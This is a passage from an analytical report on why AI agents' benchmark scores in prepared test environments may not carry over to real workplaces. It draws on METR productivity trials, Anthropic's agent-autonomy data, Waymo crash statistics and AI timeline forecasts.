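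These differences can't all be effects of the environment. The program wrote new tasks for every version, so the tasks changed along with the tools. Li and colleagues call the comparisons counterfactual, but a true counterfactual would run the same tasks before and after a change, using only tasks that are possible in both versions.

**Generation by AI.** *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents to build environments from short themes, for an average of $4.12 each. A language model turns each theme into detailed rules. Coding agents then write the program, a level generator and a checker, and fix their own errors. An environment passes if a simple agent can run in it without a crash, the generator produces levels with a reachable goal, and a weaker model doesn't consistently beat a stronger one. Of the environments built from 100 themes, 65 passed, and Zhang and colleagues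 kept 36 that were varied and neither too easy nor too hard.

The third check removes environments where the rewards are close to random, but it could also remove genuine environments that suit the weaker model. If such environments exist in the field, a test without them will make rankings look more stable than they are. Dropping the easiest and hardest environments also makes the average score depend partly on which environments were kept. METR's tasks have a similar bias. Kwa says builders mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two.

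The environments are small games, with about six possible actions and 470 lines of code on average. Eight of the 36 have deliberately counterintuitive rules, for example that poison restores health and water reduces it. Zhang and colleagues included these to test whether agents learn from experience or rely on the meaning of words. Few offices have rules like these, so an average over the 36 games is little evidence of how an agent would cope with a company's software.

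Copying a real system avoids the problem of invented rules. WorkWorlds used one company's records in this way, and SaaS-Bench runs the same business software that companies use. A full copy also preserves combinations of old versions, odd settings and half-finished work that no designer would think to include. Most of the work is done by people, who have to obtain permission, remove private information and make the copy run on its own. Those steps can also remove part of what made the system difficult, such as its passwords, its connections to suppliers and the colleagues who edit its files. Companies with the most disorderly systems may also be the least willing to share them.

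**Live systems.** Testing agents on a live system avoids the need to build a copy of it, but nobody can repeat the test exactly. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* contrasts two benchmarks of web research. Agents search the live web in BrowseComp and a fixed collection of verified documents in BrowseComp-Plus, which makes it easier to tell when the agent caused a wrong answer.

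Testers who use the live web can run the competing agents at the same time and in random order, so that changes to the web affect all of them about equally. This keeps the comparison fair, but each agent's absolute score still depends on when the test was run. Mistakes in a live system also have real consequences. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason for using simulations, along with cost and privacy. Live tests are therefore most practical for tasks that an agent can do with read-only access.

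A sensible programme would probably use a small sample of real systems to find out which differences matter, and easily generated artificial variation to measure each one precisely.

### Matching the field

People who build artificial environments choose how many of each kind to include, and the proportions rarely match those in the field. Suppose a test suite contains equal numbers of the four kinds of site in the ten-site example, where the agent's success rates are 0.95, 0.70, 0.20 and 0. The suite's average is 0.46, compared with the company's true average of 0.73, because half of the suite is made up of the two worst kinds. A more varied test can therefore understate field performance, even though testing in a single tidy container overstates it.

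The remedy is to reweight the results. The tester calculates the success rate $\hat{p}_k$ for each kind of environment *k* and averages the rates using the kinds' shares of the field, $w_k$:

$$\hat{p}_F = \sum_k w_k\,\hat{p}_k$$

With shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the estimate is 0.73 again. Reweighting can also make a test more precise. The standard error is 0.03 with 25 environments of each kind and one run in each, compared with 0.04 for 100 environments drawn at random, because chance no longer affects how many bad sites the sample contains. A tester can include extra environments of a rare, troublesome kind to study it, then weight them by their actual share in the average.

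The shares are usually the weakest part of the estimate. If the true shares were 50%, 20%, 15% and 15%, the average would be about 0.65, and the estimate would be off by more than 0.08, over twice the standard error. A company can get some shares from its records of operating systems, software versions and permissions, but it is unlikely to have a record of how many folders contain outdated instructions.

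Testers sometimes need to know how often features occur together, as well as how often each occurs. In OpenApps, UI-TARS had trouble with the dark theme only on a high-resolution screen, so a tester would need to know how many people use both. These figures should also describe the machines on which people use agents, or plan to, and those machines may be better maintained than average.

No weighting can correct for a kind of environment that the suite lacks, such as the sites where the agent always fails. But a tester who knew that 10% of sites were of an untested kind could still report limits on the company's average success rate. If the agent averaged 0.81 at the other sites, the company's average would have to be between 0.73 and 0.83, because the success rate at the untested sites must be between 0 and 1.

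Measuring how varied a suite is does not show whether it resembles the field. The 200 versions of the online shop contain 384 different tools, compared with 51 in the original, but nobody has checked whether real shops change in those ways or at that rate. In their survey, Li, Jin and colleagues conclude that methods for checking whether environments work correctly are well established, but that there is too little research on how to assess their diversity and fidelity.

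### When tests become training material

Developers also need varied environments with automatic scoring for reinforcement learning. In Kwa's words, "anything automatically gradable can be an RL environment". Researchers who build such tests often encourage developers to train on them. Liu and colleagues released NetConfArena publicly and suggest training models on its successful runs, with the failed runs as examples of what to avoid.

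Training on generated environments can produce real skill. An agent that has configured thousands of different small networks should be better at configuring networks, and fresh random values prevent it from simply memorising answers. But the skill may extend only as far as the variation in the generator. Suppose a generator covers the kinds of environment that make up 60% of the field, and an agent succeeds 70% of the time everywhere. If training raises its success to 95% in those environments and changes nothing elsewhere, its test score rises to 95% but its field average rises only to 85%. A test that was accurate before training now overstates the agent's success by 10 points.

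To check whether an agent does well only on environments like those its test generator makes, a tester could hold back whole kinds of environment, preferably from another source, and compare scores on the two sets. An agent might, for example, score 95% on the generator's environments and 70% on the others. New seeds would not reveal this gap, because they come from the same generator. Testers have to keep the second set private and replace it as developers learn to imitate it, which is expensive if the set consists of copies of real systems. Live systems are harder to train on in bulk, though developers can build imitations of those too.

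Testers and the companies whose agents they test are therefore competing to build realistic environments, and the companies have far more money. But as the companies' training environments get better, more of their agents' improvement should carry over to real work.

### What an evaluation report should state

Readers can't judge how far a score applies to their own systems unless they know where it came from. A report on an agent evaluation should therefore state:

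- which field environments the score is supposed to represent, and whether the aim is to rank agents or to estimate how often they succeed;
- how many environments the testers used, how they obtained them, and how many candidates they rejected and why;
- what differed between the environments and what stayed the same, including installed software, network access and permissions;
- how many runs the agent made in each environment and its success rate in each, with a standard error that treats environments, not runs, as the sample;
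- how the testers confirmed that each task was possible, and whether they did so in every environment or only in one;
- what weights they used in the average and where those came from;
- whether the developer could have trained on these environments or on others from the same generator;
- for a live test, the dates of the runs and a record of what the agent saw.

A company with many sites like the ten in the example could report its main result this way: "The agent was run five times at each of 20 sites, drawn at random from all the sites where the company plans to use it. It completed 73% of tasks, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. It succeeded in at least four of the five runs at 13 sites and failed all five at three. An employee had already completed the same tasks at all 20 sites, including those three."

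## Evidence from agents at work

Most evidence about agents in the field comes from ordinary use rather than tests at randomly chosen sites. This evidence covers far more environments than any benchmark, but nobody assigned agents to the environments at random or gave them the same task in two environments. In a May report on its survey of AI users, METR (2026) describes such evidence as cheap, very large in scale and covering a broad range of tasks, but typically subject to selection effects and hard to interpret.

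People learn where an agent works well and can choose to use it only there, which raises its success rate in field data. If employees at the company with ten sites stopped using the agent at the two worst, its recorded success rate would rise from 73% to 89% without any improvement in the agent. A test builder would get the same figure by leaving those sites out. Field data also include tasks that people helped with. When an employee types in a missing password, a task that would probably have failed can succeed, and a log that counts only finished tasks will include it among the agent's successes. Field data are therefore better evidence of how useful agents are where people already use them than of how well they would work alone elsewhere.

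### Developers in their own repositories

A randomised experiment removes part of this problem, because chance decides when people use AI. The best-known one, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), is now mainly of historical interest. In it, 16 programmers completed 246 real issues in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI on each issue. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

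Issues took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, so users' impressions are evidently a poor substitute for measurement.

The repositories were ten years old on average and had more than 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two concern the environment. The repositories were large and complex, and the AI did not use important unwritten knowledge. A third is that the programmers knew the code well, which makes people faster without making the AI worse. The other two are that the programmers were too optimistic about AI and that its output was unreliable, so they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to test these explanations separately.

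Each programmer worked in the same repository with and without AI, which makes it more credible that AI caused the 19% slowdown, but the trial did not vary the environment. In an earlier laboratory study that Becker and colleagues cite, AI made programmers 56% faster at writing a very simple web server. That study differed from METR's in its task, participants and code, so comparing the two doesn't show how much unfamiliar or complicated repositories hinder an agent. Both studies also measured how fast people work with AI, not whether the AI could have finished the work alone.

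METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one described avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work slowly. Programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long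 each task took.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and AI saves 4% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The overall saving is 21%, but if the programmer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, it will measure only 4%. Unlike benchmark builders, who tend to drop environments in which agents fail, these programmers dropped the tasks on which agents helped most. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates.

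The second trial also gives a weak reason to doubt that large, old repositories were the main cause of the earlier slowdown. Some of the newcomers' projects were smaller and less mature, so AI should have helped them more if size and age were the problem. Instead, the estimated time saving was smaller for newcomers than for returning programmers. But the newcomers' interval lies entirely within the returning programmers' interval, and the two groups may have withheld different kinds of tasks from the trial.

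### Tests built from paid work

Researchers can also test agents on the kind of work people pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this with real freelance projects. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects for which an agent's work is comparable in quality to a human professional's. The best agent on the index reached 2.5%, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), a newer benchmark of professional work in healthcare and finance. That score dates from the index's launch in October 2025 and is a poor guide to current agents.

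*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is more recent and covers more kinds of work. More than 250 industry experts helped build its more than 1,000 tasks, which span 55 non-physical fields. In the results published in June, agents fully passed less than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier. This is an average over common combinations of model and scaffold, so the best combination may have done better. Like ShellBench's pass rate, this measure gives no credit for partly correct work.

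Much of the work that clients pay for is hard in any environment, so these scores are not proof that leaving tidy environments makes agents fail. An agent that cannot design a convincing building will not design one on a better-equipped machine, and a client who rejects the drawings learns nothing about whether the agent can cope with unfamiliar software.

Even when the brief and files come from a real client, testers still decide which machine the agent gets, which programs it has and what else it can see. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), for example, investment bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote 480 tasks inside 33 constructed "worlds" of files and software, an average of about 15 tasks per world. A tester could therefore see whether agents do worse in some worlds than in others, but the tasks differ too, so the scores would not show why.

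The preparation can shift a score in either direction. If the test machine lacks a design program that any freelancer would own, the score understates what an agent could do at work. If the client's original folder held five conflicting versions of the brief and the testers supplied only the right one, the score overstates it. Measuring either effect requires running the same job in both environments, as Hua and Lian did with the pharmaceutical company's files. Outsiders can't easily do this with the Remote Labor Index or Agents' Last Exam because, according to *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), these tests release only some of their tasks or restrict access to the reference answers. The restrictions do make it harder for developers to train on the tests.

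### How much people let agents do

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can observe agents in a much wider range of environments. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about a million actions by customers' agents, as well as sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The researchers timed each turn, from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026.

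A faster model finishes the same work sooner, so a short turn isn't evidence of a weak agent. An agent's reasons for stopping are more useful than the length of its turns for judging the environment. The table lists the common reasons Claude Code stopped on its own. The judgments about the environment in the last column are this report's, not Anthropic's.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Would a better-prepared environment have avoided it? |
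|---|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice of approaches | 35% | No |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Sometimes |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | No |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | Yes |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Often |

On this reading, the environment accounts for between 12% and 44% of the stops. When people interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which may also have been absent from the files. These figures are rough because Claude itself classified the reasons, and they are shares of stops, not tasks. A missing password may delay the agent by a minute when someone is at the keyboard, but it would end the task if the agent were working alone. Logs of supervised work can therefore make an environment look easier than it would be for an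 agent without help.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were gradually trusting existing models more. Anthropic also compares turn lengths with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, though it acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable. The comparison is weak evidence that agents could handle more autonomy in the field, because METR obtained its estimate in prepared environments. People may have good reasons, specific to their own systems, for limiting agents' autonomy.

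Newer users let Claude Code act without their approval for each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have monitored the agent instead of approving its actions in advance, so it had more freedom but was not necessarily working unsupervised.

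Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on users' most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is first-hand evidence of real improvement at one site, but it is less informative about other sites because Anthropic makes both the model and the scaffold. When an agent runs into trouble, Anthropic's staff can change either of these, which few companies can do, or change their own code and documentation.

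Counts of AI-written code have a similar weakness as evidence of autonomy. METR's February update puts Claude Code's share of all commits (saved changes to a project) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, at about 4%. But a commit may follow an hour of human correction, and people choose which projects to give an agent. A company that had built its systems around its agents could report a far higher share, but this wouldn't show that those agents would do as well in anyone else's repository.

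Larger samples don't necessarily help. In a later study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions per person. If a session goes badly, one other session on the same machine is seldom enough to show whether the machine or the request caused the problem.

### Waymo on streets and freeways

The performance of driverless cars in the field is better documented than that of software agents, because US companies must report their crashes and human drivers on the same streets provide a comparison. Waymo's taxis are not language-model agents, but they also work autonomously in environments that nobody arranged for a test. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same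 distance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body separate from Waymo, found a similar result in older data. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of any kind that people would normally report to the police. The two sources give similar averages but differ on which cities suit Waymo best.

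| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Reduction in injury crashes (Waymo) | Reduction in police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% more crashes |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | not studied |
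| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 68% |

Among the four cities in both studies, San Francisco and Austin have the largest reductions by Waymo's measure and the smallest by the IIHS measure. The studies cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts the human rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The IIHS study also had a small sample for Austin. An average can evidently be reliable even when the estimates for individual environments are very uncertain.

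Much of the variation in Waymo's percentages comes from the human drivers. Their injury rate in San Francisco is more than three times that in Phoenix, while Waymo's highest rate is about 1.7 times its lowest. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce differences at least this large between Waymo's city rates about one time in five. To judge how sensitive an agent is to its environment, an evaluator should therefore look at the agent's own success rate in each place before comparing it with people's.

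Despite this steady record, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo in November 2026 from operating or testing its driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars an imminent hazard to public safety. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department acted because three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, where workers and equipment were present, and another had appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets.

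The crash figures could hardly have predicted this. The human rates that Waymo uses for comparison exclude freeways, and a car that drives into a closure adds nothing to the count unless it hits something. Even if a rare setting did lead to more crashes, it would barely affect the total. Suppose one mile in 10,000 ran through places where an injury crash was 100 times as likely as elsewhere. Over 271 million miles, those places would add about two crashes to a total of roughly 180, and chance can easily change a total of that size by 13.

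The three cars shared a driving system and entered the same closure, so their errors count as little more than one failure. The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May, and Waymo took corrective action, but cars drove into a construction zone again in November. Roadworks differ from site to site and change from day to day, so a fix that works for the closures engineers have studied may not work at the next one. California's order will stay in force until Waymo satisfies the department that its corrections work.

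### Adapting the workplace to the agent

The argument that test scores overstate autonomy assumes that agents do not make up for the performance they lose in the field. But an organisation can do this for them by preparing the environment or keeping them out of places where they do badly. Waymo, for example, was already restricting where its cars drove before the order. It allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

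Restricting an agent's scope can raise its success rate without increasing the amount of work it completes. If the company with ten sites has ten tasks at each, the agent completes 73 of the 100. After the company withdraws it from the two worst sites, the agent completes 71 of the remaining 80. Its success rate rises from 73% to 89%, but people must do 29 tasks instead of 27. The change may still be worthwhile, because nobody has to find and undo the agent's failures at those two sites. Anyone reporting the higher success rate should also report how much work the company took away from the agent.

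Preparing an environment can also increase the amount of work an agent completes. If the company made the site where the agent always failed as good as the six best, the agent would complete 82 or 83 tasks out of 100. Preparation might mean deleting outdated records, creating an account with the right permissions or writing down a procedure that only the staff know. METR's first trial and Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments with more detailed prompts both suggest that writing down such procedures matters.

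Organisations limit what their agents can do. In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, 80% of actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. These limits make mistakes less harmful, but they can also stop an agent from finishing its task, as the requests for missing access in Claude Code show. An organisation must therefore decide how much autonomy to give up for safety, and a low completion rate may partly reflect that choice.

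Whether success in an adapted workplace counts as field autonomy depends on how the workplace was adapted. An updated manual or a repaired server becomes part of an environment that exists for its own purposes. New employees also need an account, a working computer and some instructions, but their work still counts as their own. By the same standard, an agent that completes its tasks in a well-kept office without further help is autonomous there.

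Preparation for a single task is different. When someone picks the nine relevant files before each assignment, as the experts did in WorkWorlds, the agent still receives human help with every task, only earlier than usual. Preparation time per task is a practical way to distinguish this from preparation that serves many tasks. If an engineer spends 10 hours preparing a system and the agent then completes 1,000 tasks that would each take a person an hour, the preparation equals 1% of the human work replaced. If the agent completes only 20 such tasks before the system changes and needs preparing again, it equals half. A company that reports an agent's success rate could also report the hours its staff spent on preparation, supervision and correction.

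Autonomy of this kind also has limits. Engineers classify Waymo's cars as Level 4, which means that they can do all the driving without supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would do so under all conditions, and the institute notes that none exists. A claim that a software agent is autonomous should also state which systems, permissions and kinds of work the claim covers. An agent may be fully autonomous within those limits and still fail in another office that nobody has prepared for it.

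Organisations will prepare their systems only for agents they want there, and only against problems they know about. If a system's owner has made no such preparations, an agent must deal with the environment as it is.

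## Forecasts and risk assessments

Forecasters use time horizons to estimate when agents will be able to do work of a given length. If agents can handle only shorter tasks in the field than in tests, the estimated dates will be too early. The size of the error depends mainly on whether the gap stays the same as agents improve.

### A shorter horizon or a slower trend

Suppose an agent's horizon in the field is always shorter than its test horizon by a constant factor *k*. The field horizon then reaches any given length later than the test horizon does, with a delay of

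$$\text{delay} = D \times \log_2 k$$

where *D* is the time in which test horizons double. Estimates of *D* have fallen. Kwa and colleagues found about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, lowered their estimates from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and the figures from METR's November update give 3.6.

| Field horizon is shorter by a factor of | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
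|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| 40 | 19 months | 23 months | 37 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 29 months | 47 months |

A time horizon 10 times shorter in the field than in the test is a large gap. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, an agent that completes half of the tasks of a given length in the test would complete only 12% of them in the field. The forecast would still be wrong by only a year or two. A fall from 50% to 40% corresponds to a horizon 1.6 times shorter and a delay of about three months. The loss in WorkWorlds was about that size, although that study counted criteria, not whole tasks.

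Slower growth in the field would delay a forecast much more than a lower starting level would. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in 2025. If horizons doubled every 207 days from there, they would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, in 3.7 years. Starting from a field horizon half as long would add 0.6 years, and starting from one a tenth as long would add 1.9 years. If field horizons instead took twice as long to double, the wait would be 3.7 years longer.

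The gap itself may also grow or shrink. If *k* doubles every *D*ₖ months, the field horizon's doubling time is

$$D_F = \frac{1}{1/D - 1/D_k}$$

With test horizons doubling every 4.3 months and the gap doubling every year, field horizons would double every 6.7 months. If the gap halved every year instead, field horizons would double about every 3.2 months.

### Evidence about the level and evidence about the trend

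Most experiments on environments measure the gap at a single point in time. WorkWorlds compared three agents in two environments in one year, and DeployBench tested five models on bare machines. Neither can show whether the gap is closing, because nobody has repeated the same comparison with several generations of agents.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of METR's trend than in any one model's time horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together. Likewise, the slope would not change if prepared environments overstated every horizon by the same factor. But the data can't be used to detect a growing gap between test scores and autonomy in the field, because they include no field environments. The closest evidence is that agents improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones, though even the messier tasks had prepared environments.

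OpenAI's record of research tasks that agents completed without intervention is one of the few sources on how autonomy in the field is changing. Assuming the same logistic curve, with the 80% horizon again a fifth of the 50% horizon, the increases in completion rates between March and October 2026 imply that the field horizon doubled every three to four months, about as fast as METR's test horizons. The October figures, such as 46% for tasks of two to four hours, imply a field horizon of about two and a half hours. That is a sixteenth of a 40-hour week, a gap of four doublings, which would put field horizons about 14 months behind test horizons at the current pace.

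This calculation is rough, because the assignments may have changed over those months and the factor of 16 reflects more than differences between machines. It also describes a company that makes its own agents. Still, it suggests that levels can differ greatly even when trends are similar.

The trend in agents' time horizons on tests isn't perfectly steady. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put their doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be over 40 hours. By November the strongest agents had a horizon of about a working week, although on a new set of tasks. An error of that size in the trend matters about as much as a moderate gap between test and field environments.

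### Reliability across many sites

Many uses of an agent require it to succeed far more than half the time. Within METR's suite, requiring a higher success rate shortens the time horizon by another roughly constant factor. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as 50% horizons. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, extended the curve and estimated that a 99% horizon would be roughly 100 times shorter than a 50% one. If horizons doubled every 4.3 months, agents would then reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about two and a half years after they reached 50%.

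That extrapolation assumes that short enough tasks are nearly always possible. Some field environments stop an agent however short the task is, for example because it has no permission to run anything. If a share *q* of sites is like this, average success across sites is

$$p = \frac{1-q}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

with *t* and β as in the time-horizon formula and *h* as the agent's 50% horizon at the other sites. The table shows the effect for an agent with *h* equal to 40 hours when it is blocked at one site in ten.

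| Required success rate across sites | Horizon with no blocked sites | Horizon with one site in ten blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 31 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 95% | 1.3 hours | None |

The blocked sites hardly affect the 50% horizon, but they make a 95% success rate impossible for tasks of any length. A model with twice the horizon would double the other figures in the last column but still have no 95% horizon. Reliability across many sites therefore depends on how quickly *q* falls. It may fall quickly if agents learn to fix problems in their environments, as they have with missing packages, or slowly if thousands of system owners have to grant access. The trend in 50% horizons doesn't indicate which is more likely.

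### How forecasting models treat the gap

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, drew on two methods for predicting when AI could replace a leading company's best programmers. One extrapolated time horizons. The other, the benchmarks-and-gaps model, first estimated when agents would do as well as skilled people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. It then added time for each difference between the benchmark and the job, such as larger codebases and the lack of ready-made feedback. This method makes the gap explicit, but the forecasters had to estimate the length of each delay largely by judgment, and they could have left out a difference that mattered.

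The project's later AI Futures Model predicts when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming, a milestone called Automated Coder. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier models. A significant part of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated, and the environment gap was not the main stated reason.

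This model accounts for the gap through the horizon that agents must reach in tests before they count as an Automated Coder. If horizons are ten times shorter in the field than in tests, a forecaster can make the required horizon ten times longer. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one of one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. The requirement covers every difference between the test and the job, so it is impossible to tell how much of it allows for unfamiliar environments.

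Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe this as a huge weakness of the method. They are unsure which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The example of blocked sites shows one way that no finite horizon might. They therefore added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that current uplift is 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in May 2028.

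Uplift largely avoids the problem of prepared environments because people measure it in their own codebases, but the quality of the measurements is a weakness. Anthropic's employees reported that their uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while METR's trial with outside programmers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 and was probably biased downwards. The horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters' overall medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

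METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, leaves out time horizons altogether. Kwa objects that the AI Futures Model is too sensitive to whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, an assumption that could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His model has 8 parameters instead of 33. It predicts the share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can automate from effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

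$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E_{1/2}/E)^{v}}$$

Here *E* is the effective compute of the best AI, *E*₁⸝₂ is the level at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation spreads after that. An environment gap that is the same for every task would raise *E*₁⸝₂ and delay the whole curve. If some tasks have much harder environments than others, *v* would be lower, and the last tasks would take far longer to automate than the first.

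Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at one end of Kwa's range for *v* and about 240 million times as much at the other. At the growth rates Kwa assumes for 2026, these increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years respectively, before allowing for any acceleration from automation itself. In his sensitivity analysis, *v* is one of the two parameters that delay the result most. He suggests estimating it partly from time horizons, perhaps with a correction for the difference between real and benchmark horizons.

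The model also assumes that people must do all the tasks AI can't, so automating a fraction *f* of the work speeds up research by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *f*). If agents failed in the environments where 5% of the work takes place, research could go at most 20 times as fast, however well they did elsewhere. In practice, a company would probably move that work or repair those environments.

Soon after METR published its first results, Epoch AI asked why people had not already automated most tasks that take under an hour. It gave three reasons. First, time horizons vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. For example, a similar analysis of chess would have given the programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Second, many jobs need much higher reliability than 50%. Third, real tasks depend on context that the AI doesn't have.

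The post illustrates the third reason with email. A model can write a good reply in seconds, but it may lack information about the user's schedule, whether the user wants the job on offer, or what two people agreed in a conversation last week. Access to a calendar would supply the schedule, but nobody wrote down the conversation, so even an excellent agent could not find it. Better models will not close this part of the gap unless people also record more of what they do. Epoch AI nonetheless considered METR's doubling time meaningful and advised readers to give it more weight than the horizon itself.

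Some sceptics accept that the test trend will continue but expect progress at work to fall further behind it, so that *k* grows. They predict that agents will pass eight-hour tests on schedule, but that a company will not reliably get a day's work from an agent given an engineer's computer. Their view is reasonable if developers improve agents mostly by training them in environments like those in the tests. OpenAI's figures are some evidence against it, but only for work at one AI company.

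### Faster progress at Anthropic

Recent forecasts have changed mainly because of evidence about the speed of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its central conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's contribution to research.

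The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the full argument.

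Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which had a probability of less than 4% in even their most aggressive model. All of them now think a company will probably be able to replace its human researchers with AI in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this an even chance of happening before 2029.

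Faster progress makes a constant gap less important. If the doubling time fell from 4.3 months to half that, a tenfold gap would mean a delay of 7 months instead of 14. But METR's finding is not evidence that the gap has narrowed, because the benchmarks behind it don't compare prepared environments with others.

How much environments matter to a forecast also depends on what it predicts. To automate AI research, agents need to work well inside a few companies whose staff know the agents' weaknesses and can adapt their own systems. That is a narrow range of environments, so a large average gap between test scores and autonomy in the field across the economy would hardly delay this milestone. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work. That covers a far wider range of environments, including offices where much of the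 necessary information is not in any file. Even after AI had the ability, those offices could take years to use it.

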